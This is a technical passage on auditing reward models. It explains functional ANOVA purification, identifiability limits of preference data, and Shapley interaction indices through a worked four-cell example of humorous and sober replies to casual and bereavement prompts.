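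In the four-cell example with q = 0.75, each matched cell has a weight of 3/8 and each mismatched cell 1/8. The algorithm starts with the entire score in the interaction. The row for the casual request averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, and the row for the bereavement averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5. After the algorithm subtracts these averages, the humorous column averages 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−4.5) = −0.75 and the sober column averages +0.75, so it moves a gap of 1.5 points into the response effect. The rows then no longer average to zero, so the algorithm begins a new round.

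| Step | Casual, humorous | Casual, sober | Bereavement, humorous | Bereavement, sober | Prompt effect (casual minus bereavement) | Response effect (sober minus humorous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows, round 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Columns, round 1 | 1.25 | −2.25 | −3.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rows, round 2 | 0.875 | −2.625 | −3.375 | 1.125 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
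| Columns, round 2 | 1.063 | −2.813 | −3.188 | 0.938 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Limit | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A final step moves the overall average, 3, from the main effects into m. The components for the humorous reply to the bereavement then add up to 3 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −2, the original score.

Each round here leaves a quarter of the previous error in the response effect. For other values of q, the fraction is (2q − 1)². With independent inputs, one round is enough. At q = 0.99, each round leaves 96% of the error, because mismatched pairs are so rare that a response effect is hard to tell from a prompt effect under these weights.

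Purification can change an interpretation considerably. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices in California, and its interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until they purified it. They also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that the sizes of the main effects varied a good deal with the weights used for purification. They conclude that the correct weights are those of the true data distribution, which seems sensible for houses or defendants but causes problems when the inputs are prompts and responses.

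### Conditions for a unique answer

Hierarchical orthogonality gives a unique decomposition only if the inputs are not too strongly dependent on each other. Mathematicians have stated this requirement in several ways.

Chastaing and colleagues require the joint density of the inputs (relative to a product of measures on the separate inputs) to be everywhere at least M times the product of the marginal densities, for some constant M with 0 < M ≤ 1. With more than two inputs, this must hold for every way of dividing them into two groups. In practice, no combination of input values can be much rarer than it would be if the inputs were independent. In the four-cell example, the largest possible M is 2(1 − q) when q is at least 0.5. It falls to 0.5 at q = 0.75 and to zero at q = 1, where the condition fails.

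Il Idrissi and colleagues use weaker assumptions. For two inputs, these mean that only a constant can be computed with certainty both from the first input alone and from the second alone, and that the highest correlation between a function of one input and a function of the other is below 1. In the example, that correlation is 2q − 1 for q above 0.5, so their result also covers every q strictly between 0.5 and 1.

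The two theorems from 2026 add explicit formulas. For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues assume that each input ranges over a bounded interval and that the joint density p satisfies 0 < c₁ ≤ p(x) ≤ c₂ < ∞ everywhere in the resulting box. Earlier work had already established uniqueness under such conditions. Ferrere and colleagues add a family of building blocks for each component, made by dividing products of polynomials by the joint density of that component's inputs. One can then find the decomposition by estimating coefficients, but they leave open how accurately one can do this from a given amount of data.

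*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hierarchically orthogonal decomposition always exists for categorical inputs, however the inputs depend on each other. The decomposition is guaranteed to be unique only with *full support*, meaning that every combination of categories has a positive probability. Its building blocks are patterns of signs divided by the probability of each combination. This is why the interaction in the limit in the purification table is three times as large in the mismatched cells, which are a third as likely.

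A single missing combination can hide an interaction. Suppose the data contain no humorous replies to bereavement messages. The other three scores, 4, 2 and 4, fit an additive formula exactly: a sober tone lowers the score by 2 points, and a bereavement message raises it by 2. Ferrere and colleagues would call this the canonical decomposition for such data because it is the simplest. Extending it to the missing cell predicts a score of 4 + 2 = 6 for a humorous reply to a bereavement message, but the reward model actually gives that reply −2.

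Their experiments show that main effects explain a model's output on the observed data much better for some tasks than for others. A mushroom dataset covers 8,124 of about 10¹⁴ possible feature combinations, and main effects alone reproduce a classifier's output on it almost perfectly. For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explain 0.3% of the variance, as expected, since a card's value depends on the rest of the hand. Neither result describes how the models behave on combinations absent from the data.

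### When each response occurs with only one prompt

A collection of chat transcripts is far from meeting these conditions. If each distinct text counts as a category, full support requires every response in the collection to occur with every prompt. A short reply such as "Yes" may occur with many prompts, but a reply of several hundred words normally occurs with only one. Collecting more transcripts doesn't help much, because they also add new responses.

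Suppose that every response occurs with exactly one prompt, and write x(y) for the prompt that goes with y. The score of a real pair is then r(x(y), y), which depends on y alone. The same is true of any other function of the pair, including the interaction g. Hierarchical orthogonality requires g to be orthogonal to every function of the response, which now includes g itself, so the average of g² is zero. The interaction is therefore zero by definition, even if r(x, y) depends strongly on x.

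This is the last row of the table of matched shares. At q = 1, humorous replies go only to casual requests and sober replies only to bereavements, and all of them score 4. An auditor who averaged over these pairs would find no interaction and no difference between the two kinds of reply. If sober replies to bereavements scored 5 instead, the auditor could attribute the extra point to either the prompt or the response. Ferrere and colleagues use the same situation, two inputs that are always equal, to show how attribution can be arbitrary. They stress that the ambiguity comes from the data and affects any additive method.

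Uniqueness can also fail even when some responses occur with several prompts. Suppose that French prompts always get French replies and other prompts never do. An auditor can then tell from either text alone whether the conversation is in French, which breaks the first assumption of Il Idrissi and colleagues. If the reward model gives French conversations an extra point, that point could go into a(x) or b(y), and no average over real conversations would determine which.

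A language model gives every possible response some probability under every prompt, because the softmax that usually computes its probabilities never produces an exact zero. If texts have a maximum length, this gives full support, so the theorem for categorical inputs applies and the decomposition is unique. But a request for a recipe is so unlikely to produce a particular letter of condolence that no sample will ever contain the pair, and an auditor would therefore lack the data to estimate the decomposition.

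Sorting the texts into broad categories, such as casual requests and sober replies, makes every combination easier to find. The components then describe average scores for categories, and they depend on which texts represent each category. Some categories may still tend to occur together, as sober replies and bereavements do.

### Real pairs or artificial pairs

The auditor must therefore choose between two reference distributions. Averages over real prompt-response pairs can't separate the part of the score due to the response alone from the part due to how well it fits the prompt. Averages over artificial pairs, made by combining prompts with responses to other prompts, can separate them, but they rely on scores the reward model was never trained to give.

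Artificial pairs make the decomposition unique. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kong and Kim, 2025) states the theorem that if every component averages to zero over each of its inputs, using that input's own distribution, the decomposition is unique over the product of those distributions. An auditor gets a product distribution by shuffling the prompts. In the example with q = 1, the shuffled pairs fill all four cells equally, which restores the 2-point effect of sobriety and the interaction's share of two thirds.

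But the 2 points come entirely from the artificial pairs. With the scores of the real pairs written in as 4, the response effect is

½ [ r(casual, sober) + 4 ] − ½ [ 4 + r(bereavement, humorous) ] = ½ [ r(casual, sober) − r(bereavement, humorous) ].

The two real scores cancel. Another reward model might agree with the original on every real conversation but give −2 to the sober reply to the casual request and +2 to the joke about the bereavement. Its main effect would then be −2 instead of +2.

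Preference training does little to constrain a reward model's scores for mismatched prompts and responses, because annotators normally compare responses written for the same prompt. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in other uses of machine learning. When each input is averaged over separately, the model is evaluated at unrealistic combinations of inputs, and the results can be inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. Experiments with mismatched pairs are needed to show how badly this affects reward models.

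A compromise is to keep the real prompts for a given response and measure how the reward changes when another response replaces it. Iwasawa and Matsumori define a decomposition of this kind, which compares each value of an input with a reference value chosen by the analyst. If the humorous reply is the reference, the calculation at q = 1 uses the conversations that received a sober reply, which are all about bereavements, and sobriety appears to add 6 points. If the sober reply is the reference, the calculation uses the casual requests, and sobriety appears to subtract 2 points. Both are correct reward gaps, but each still depends on one artificial pair of prompt and response.

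The empty cells matter most in reinforcement learning, where the language model generates new responses and may well write a joke for a bereaved user. The score of −2 for that joke is then one of the most important in the table, but averages over the real pairs at q = 1 never include it.

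## What preference comparisons can and cannot identify

Finding a unique split of a finished reward model is a separate problem from finding one for the human preferences behind it. An auditor can query the model on any prompt and response, including pairs that nobody would write, so functional ANOVA gives a unique split once the auditor chooses a reference distribution with independent prompts and responses. But if two different reward functions fit the annotators' choices equally well, a unique split of one of them may describe an accident of training rather than what people prefer.

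### Adding a constant to every score for a prompt

Take any reward r(x, y) and any function c(x) of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on this gap, so they don't change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show in an appendix that the training loss, the accuracy on labelled pairs and the ranking within each prompt also stay the same. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift doesn't change either. In the formula for the trained language model, the shift multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

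The converse holds if the choice probabilities are known for every pair of responses to a prompt. Two rewards that give the same probabilities must have the same gaps, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. So for any fixed response y₀, r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀) for every y, and the right-hand side depends only on x. Knowing all these probabilities would therefore determine the reward up to c(x).

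Real preference datasets leave out many possible comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general condition for identifying scores from the comparisons that remain, using a graph with a dot for each response to a prompt and a line between any two that annotators compared. If the lines connect all the dots, and some set of scores fits the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to one constant. If the dots fall into separate groups, each group has its own constant. With only two responses per prompt, every other possible response is unconnected, so its score could be anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the learned reward as only partially identified and limited to the comparisons that the data cover.

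Even the gap between the two labelled responses is uncertain if only one annotator has compared them. A larger gap makes that annotator's choice more probable, so minimising the loss alone would push the gap towards infinity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the finite gaps of real reward models partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to give similar texts similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can recover the true gaps from sparse data if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a known numerical representation of the prompt and response. This is reassuring for new pairs that resemble the training data, but a joke paired with a bereavement message may resemble little of it.

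### Training on ratings

Some developers ask annotators to rate each response, say from 0 to 4, and train the reward model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the ratings. This loss does constrain c(x). For n responses to one prompt, with scores rⱼ, ratings hⱼ and errors eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split it as

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar means the average over the n responses. A shift has no effect on the spread of the errors around their average, but it does change the difference between the mean score and the mean rating. Suppose the ratings equal the scores in the four-cell table. Adding 10 to both scores for the casual request raises the loss for that prompt from 0 to 100, while the Bradley–Terry loss stays where it was. In their experiments, models trained with the correct mean ratings picked better-rated responses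 from a pool covering many prompts than models trained without them.

Ratings identify the prompt term only relative to how annotators use the scale. If annotators rate replies to bereaved users generously, the model learns their generosity as reward. Ratings also cover only the prompt-reply pairs that occur in the data. If humorous replies go only to casual requests and sober replies only to bereaved users, two of the four combinations have no ratings.

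### How the shift changes context-free values

If prompts and responses are independent in the reference distribution, the shift does not change the response effects, because it raises every response's average score and the overall average by the same amount, the average of c(x). With 10 added to the casual request, the four scores become 14 and 12 for the casual request and −2 and 4 for the bereavement. The overall average rises from 2 to 7, and the prompt effects grow from ±1 to ±6. The response effects are still −1 for humour and +1 for sobriety, and the interaction is still ±2.

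Averages over matched pairs are not protected in this way. As before, let q be the share of pairs in which the reply suits the prompt. Adding 10 to every score for the casual request lowers the apparent advantage of sober replies by 10(2q − 1), because humorous replies occur more often with that request.

| Matched share q | Sober minus humorous, original scores | Sober minus humorous, casual scores + 10 |
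|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −7.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 |

In the last row, humorous replies average 14 and sober replies 4, so humour appears to be worth 10 points more than sobriety. No annotator has changed a preference, and a language model trained on either set of scores would ideally behave the same way. Hooker's version of functional ANOVA avoids the problem for any q strictly between 0.5 and 1, because it assigns the whole shift to the prompt effect, but it has no unique answer at q = 1.

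The shift also affects audits that regress scores on features of the response, such as length. Lamparth and colleagues define a model's reliance on a set of features as the weights in the best linear approximation to its scores. They note that adding c(x) changes these weights, and they give a centred version that stays the same. Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes c(x), but this helps only if the responses to a prompt differ in the feature of interest. If casual requests receive only humorous replies, for example, the centred scores of those replies can't be used to estimate the effect of humour.

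A trained network must settle on some c(x) even though the comparisons do not determine it. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether the resulting score levels follow any pattern. They took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and tried to predict the average score from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a linear function of a standard embedding of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variance on unseen prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. The average was predictable to this extent even though the Bradley–Terry model leaves it unidentified. The researchers speculate that a network generalises more easily if it uses one scale for all prompts, or that refusals score low on every prompt and so give the prompts a common reference point.

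These averages mix c(x) with real differences in how well the language models answer, so the percentages do not measure c(x) alone. But if c(x) contributes to the pattern, it varies with the subject of the prompt, as the responses do, so collecting more transcripts would not average it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

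### The same two responses under several prompts

Even if we knew c(x), we could not separate the context-free part from the interaction. Suppose annotators compare a joke with a plain reply to the casual request, and a different joke with a letter of condolence for the bereavement. Their choices fit scores of 4 and 2 for the first prompt, and −2 and 4 for the second. One reward function that fits these choices gives each text its score regardless of the prompt, so it has no interaction and treats the first joke as better than the second. Another gives the same scores to the prompt and text pairs the annotators saw, but would penalise either joke after a death. Both functions fit the annotators' choices equally well.

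If each response occurs with only one prompt, the response determines the prompt, so a reward that ignores the prompt can always fit the comparisons as well as one that uses it.

To distinguish them, annotators would have to compare the same two responses under several prompts. With y₁ as the sober reply and y₂ as the humorous one, the reward gap for prompt x is

[ b(y₁) − b(y₂) ] + [ g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂) ].

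Averaging the gap over the chosen distribution of prompts gives the context-free difference, and the departures from that average give the interaction. Neither depends on the shift c(x). If annotators choose the sober reply 12% of the time for the casual request and 99.8% of the time for the bereavement, the gaps are about −2 and +6, the average is 2, and the departures are −4 and +4. Measuring the larger gap well would take many annotations, since annotators would choose the joke only about once in 400 comparisons.

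Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset close to this design. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which should hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, and argue that many preference queries ask for non-basic judgements. Their dataset has over 20,000 entries, each with a prompt, an added context and a preference between two responses. Each entry has a partner in which a different context reverses the preference. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favours verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favours the economic effects on the food industry. The preference models they tested did better with the added context but sometimes failed to use it fully.

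These data test whether a model responds to context, but they can't show how much of people's preferences is context-free, because the researchers chose pairs for which the preference reverses and GPT-4 Turbo generated the data. A more recent test in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) has a similar limit. It keeps the prompt and both responses fixed and swaps the chosen and rejected labels in some of a user's earlier comparisons, so that by the dataset's rules the user should now prefer the other response.

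Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain such comparisons. An auditor can still calculate a unique context-free part from a trained model's scores for mismatched pairs, but those scores are extrapolations, and another network with the same training loss might extrapolate differently.

### Anchors, cross-prompt comparisons and preference strength

One way to identify the prompt term is to compare responses to different prompts. Comparing reply y₁ to prompt x₁ with reply y₂ to prompt x₂ depends on r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂), so it constrains c(x₁) − c(x₂). Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and argue that cross-prompt comparisons should give more accurate labels because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Using them this way means assuming that annotators can judge a good joke about the weekend and a good letter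 of condolence on one scale of quality, and it's not obvious what their answers would mean.

*Anchors* are labels that place a single response above or below a fixed standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use them in a reward model that treats the utility of a response as normally distributed, with a mean r and a standard deviation s that both depend on the prompt and response. Comparisons alone cannot fix these, since adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The researchers add two labels, which record whether the utility reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of reaching them are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

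s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 3, and a response reaches them with probabilities of 97.7% and 69.1%. Then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0.5, so s = 3 / 1.5 = 2 and r = 4. Adding 10 to r would change both probabilities, so we can use anchors to detect a shift that comparisons don't reveal.

The result depends on the normal distribution, thresholds that mean the same thing for every prompt, and annotators who apply the same values to anchors as to comparisons. In their experiments on real preference datasets, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. If a reward model used for labeling was trained only on comparisons, its prompt term was arbitrary, and the anchor labels depend on that term. Anchors also identify r only for the kinds of pairs that receive labels, so they don't fill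 the empty cells.

Other researchers try to measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by response time or by agreement between annotators, assuming that quick or unanimous choices reflect stronger preferences. They rank only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, their method used 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that known margins of preference can recover both the reward gaps between compared responses and the scale of the comparison scores. The margins must be in fixed units of reward, share one scale across each prompt's comparisons, and satisfy one further condition.

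Better estimates of gap sizes would help anyone averaging −2 and +6. But strength still measures a gap between two scores, so c(x) cancels as before. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't support comparing a poem's score with a program's.

### Attention and default choices

All these methods assume that annotators' choices reflect what they would value on reflection. Xing relaxes this assumption with a model in which the log odds of choosing one response over another, which Bradley–Terry equates with the reward gap, are

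log odds = d + w × (true gap).

Here w ≥ 0 measures how much attention the annotator gives to the relevant difference, and d is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the more familiar format. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error but w is close to zero because annotators don't notice it.

Comparisons alone cannot separate the true gap, the attention level w, and the default d. For any choice of true gaps and attention levels, setting d to the observed log odds minus w × (true gap) reproduces the data exactly. Even if d is set to zero, any true gap with the right sign fits for some value of w. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

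This ambiguity affects even the ideal experiment, in which annotators compare the same two replies under both prompts. Suppose the observed gaps are −2 for the casual request and +6 for the bereavement. If annotators give the bereavement their full attention (w = 1) but the casual request only a third as much, the true gaps are −6 and +6, and the context-free advantage of sobriety is 0 instead of 2. If they instead attend fully to both but habitually favor sober replies, adding 2 to the log odds each time, the true gaps are −4 and +4, and the apparent context-free advantage is entirely due to habit. A Bradley–Terry model fits such a habit perfectly because the habit acts as a fixed bonus for one response.

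Uneven attention can also produce choices that no set of scores fits. Xing gives an example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0. The majority favours the better response in every pair, but annotators notice the difference between the two worst responses much more readily than the other differences, and the fitted model ranks the middle response first. In 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per chatbot could represent it. Sampling noise alone would give about 2.5% on average. Uneven attention may contribute to the cycles, but the votes pool many prompts and annotators, and preferences that differ between prompts could also produce them.

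Response times may supply some of the missing information about how much two options differ. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The experimenters set the true differences in that task. When someone compares two replies to a prompt, however, a slow choice could mean that the replies are almost equally good, that they are long, or that the difference between them is hard to see.

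## Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices

An auditor may want to explain one score, such as the 4 points for the sober reply to the bereavement message, without averaging over many conversations. The most common tool for this is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Once the auditor has decided what it means for an input to be absent, the Shapley value is unique, partly because it has no separate entry for the interaction.

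### From a score to a cooperative game

A *cooperative game* consists of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every group S of players. For a reward model, the players could be the prompt and the response, or individual sentences. Then v(S) is the score when we keep the inputs in S and replace the others, for example with a fixed *baseline* text.

To find a player's Shapley value, add the players one at a time in a random order, note how much v changes when that player arrives, and average over all the orders:

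φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
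- *Symmetry*: players who contribute equally to every group get equal values.
- *Dummy*: a player who never changes v gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

In 1959 the economist John Harsanyi gave another way to calculate it. The *Harsanyi dividend* a(S) is the pure contribution of a group, meaning what the group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. For one player it is v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group, and for two it is

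a({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

Harsanyi showed that the Shapley value splits each group's dividend equally among its members. A player therefore gets its own dividend, half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of every trio's, and so on.

### How an interaction becomes individual credit

Suppose an auditor explains the score for "bereavement, sober" against the baseline "casual, humorous". With neither input present, the score is the baseline's 4. Changing only the prompt gives −2, changing only the response gives 2, and changing both gives 4. The dividends are

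- prompt: −2 − 4 = −6
- response: 2 − 4 = −2
- jointly: 4 − (−2) − 2 + 4 = +8.

Each input gets half of the 8 points, so the Shapley values are −6 + 4 = −2 for the prompt and −2 + 4 = +2 for the response. They add up to 0, which satisfies efficiency because the two scores are equal.

Switching to a sober reply on its own loses 2 points, and the response's Shapley value is positive only because it includes a share of the joint term. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values might wrongly conclude that sobriety earns 2 points. Now suppose a second reward model gives 4 and 6 to the humorous and sober replies to the casual request, and 2 and 4 to the same replies to the bereavement. This model is additive, but its Shapley values for the same comparison are also −2 and +2, even though it gives the joke to a bereaved user 2 points and the original gives it −2.

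Splitting the joint term equally is a convention about fairness. If two people can lift a piano only together, it seems reasonable to pay them the same. It is less obvious that the prompt should get half the credit for a reply's suitability, especially since an optimiser can change only the reply.

### What it means for an input to be absent

The baseline was an arbitrary choice. If the auditor uses "casual, sober" instead, only the prompt differs from the conversation being explained, so the prompt gets +2 and the response gets 0. If the baseline is "bereavement, humorous", only the response differs, so the response gets +6 and the prompt gets 0. In both cases the joint dividend is zero, because one input never changes.

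Auditors can avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over replacements. *Random replacement* draws the absent inputs independently of those present. *Conditional sampling* draws them from the texts that normally accompany the inputs present. The table compares the two methods for "bereavement, sober". The prompts are equally common, and in the last row 90% of conversations have a suitable reply.

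| What stands in for absent inputs | Prompt alone | Response alone | Jointly | Shapley value, prompt | Shapley value, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, humorous | −6 | −2 | +8 | −2 | +2 |
| Casual, sober | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Bereavement, humorous | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Random replacement | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Conditional sampling | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Every row has the same reward model and the same score of 4. With random replacement, the dividends are the functional ANOVA components for this conversation, and the response's Shapley value is b(y) + ½ g(x, y). The same sober reply to the casual request would get 1 − 1 = 0. A response's Shapley value is therefore not its context-free part, even though it is a single number attached to the response.

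Researchers disagree about which kind of averaging is right. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) summarise the debate in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*. Some researchers argue for independent draws on causal grounds. Others object that independent draws ignore correlations between inputs and give unintelligible explanations when there are many of them. A third group thinks the choice depends on the application.

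Conditional sampling has two serious drawbacks for reward models. The first is that it can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model gives every sober reply 3 points and every humorous one 1, whatever the prompt. If half of all replies are sober and 90% of replies suit their prompts, knowing that the prompt is about a bereavement raises the expected score from 2 to 2.8, because it makes a sober reply more likely. When the reply is sober, the prompt's Shapley value is then 0.4, out of a total of 1.

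With conditional sampling, the undetermined prompt term c(x) also affects the response's credit, as it does in averages over matched pairs. Adding 10 to both scores for the casual request changes the sober reply's Shapley value in the last row of the table from +0.4 to −1.6. With a fixed baseline or random replacement, the same shift changes only the prompt's value. However, both of these methods rely on scores for pairs that may never occur in practice, such as the joke about a bereavement.

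If the players are words, the auditor has to decide how to represent a text with some of them missing. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) replaced a missing word's numerical representation with zeros, while *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) deleted the word. Both choices can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Conditional sampling would fill the gaps with plausible words, but these would often be the same words that were removed. In "I am so sorry for your loss", the last word is so predictable that it would receive almost no credit when added after the others.

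### Three indices that keep the interaction separate

An *interaction index* assigns amounts to groups of inputs as well as to single inputs. In the four-cell example with the baseline "casual, humorous", the three best-known indices all assign a joint amount of +8 to the prompt and response. The indices differ when three or more inputs interact and the auditor reports amounts only for single inputs and pairs.

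All three indices satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. These axioms do not determine a unique index, even together with efficiency, so each index needs an additional condition.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized the *Shapley interaction index* in 1999. The index adds a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction between i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For single inputs, the index is the Shapley value. The index is not efficient, meaning that its amounts need not add up to the difference between the two scores being compared. In the four-cell example, the amounts are −2, +2 and +8, which add up to 8 although the two scores are equal.

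Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the *Shapley–Taylor* index, which keeps efficiency and adds an axiom about games in which a group contributes only when all its members are present. Under this axiom, a smaller group can receive part of that contribution only if it is of the largest size on the list. When the list stops at pairs, each single input gets only what it adds to the baseline by itself, here −6 and −2.

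*Faith-Shap* also keeps efficiency, but instead of the extra axiom it uses weighted least squares to find the amounts whose sums best approximate v(S) over all groups S. The fit must match v exactly when every input is present and when none is.

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 point only if the prompt asks for sources, the reply cites some, and the citations are accurate. Then v is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The interaction of a pair in the presence of other inputs T is

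Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Here Δ is 0 if the third condition is absent and 1 if it is present. Each index is a weighted sum of Δ(T), so it equals the weight for the case where T has one member (t = 1, with n = 3).

| Index | Weight on Δ(T) | Each pair | Each single input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
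| Shapley–Taylor | 2 t! (n − t − 1)! / n! | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |

The 1/2 in the first row also follows from a formula in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023). The formula treats the pair as one player and splits the trio's dividend equally between that player and the third input.

The −1/6 results from the criterion of fit, even though no condition ever lowers the score. Let e be the amount for each single input and p the amount for each pair. Efficiency requires 3e + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − e. The fitted value is e for one condition and 2e + p = e + 1/3 for two, while the true value is 0 for both. Groups of one and two have equal weight here, so Faith-Shap minimises e² + (e + 1/3)², which gives e = −1/6 and p = 1/2. The negative amounts partly cancel the pair amounts when only two conditions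 hold. They are part of the best approximation without a three-way term, so an auditor would be wrong to read one as a penalty for citations.

If only two of the three conditions are required, the result is a majority game, in which each pair has a dividend of 1 and the trio has a dividend of −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that Shapley–Taylor gives everything to the pairs, 1/3 each, which seems right to them because no condition achieves anything alone. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each single input 1/3. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are both efficient, yet they divide the same total between single inputs and pairs in opposite ways.

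The papers that introduced Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap each include an example in which a rival index gives a poor result. For Shapley–Taylor, Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a score with three separate effects of 1 and a three-way term of c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair c/3, for a total of c. For Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues consider 11 workers who achieve nothing alone. In larger groups, each worker adds 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction. Shapley–Taylor gives each worker 0 and each pair +0.1, even though friction reduces output. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, and the Shapley interaction index gives them 0.5 and 0.

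Tsai and colleagues seem right that a worker's contribution to larger teams is relevant, and Shapley–Taylor leaves it out for single inputs. But Faith-Shap isn't the natural choice for every audit. If an auditor wants to know what happens when one feature changes from a realistic baseline, Shapley–Taylor's amounts for single inputs measure exactly that, while Faith-Shap's depend on combinations that may never occur. When there are few enough inputs, reporting all the dividends is safer, since the indices differ only in how they shorten that list.

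### The cost of the calculation

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the inputs, which is 2ⁿ scores for n inputs. Two inputs need four scores, but a 20-word reply needs more than a million if each word is an input. Scoring every combination of words in a reply of ordinary length is impossible.

Researchers therefore estimate the indices from a sample of groups. Older methods for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor draw random orders of the inputs and need many new scores to update all the estimates. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the formulas so that every score contributes to every estimate. They write the index of a group S as

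I(S) = Σ [ v(T) − v(∅) ] · γ(T, S),

where the sum runs over all groups T, and the weight γ depends only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap. In the four-cell example with the baseline "casual, humorous", the changes from the baseline are −6 for the new prompt, −2 for the new response and 0 for both. Weights of −1, −1 and +1 give the joint term, 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. Weights of +½, −½ and +½ on the same three numbers give the prompt's Shapley value, −3 + 1 + 0 = −2.

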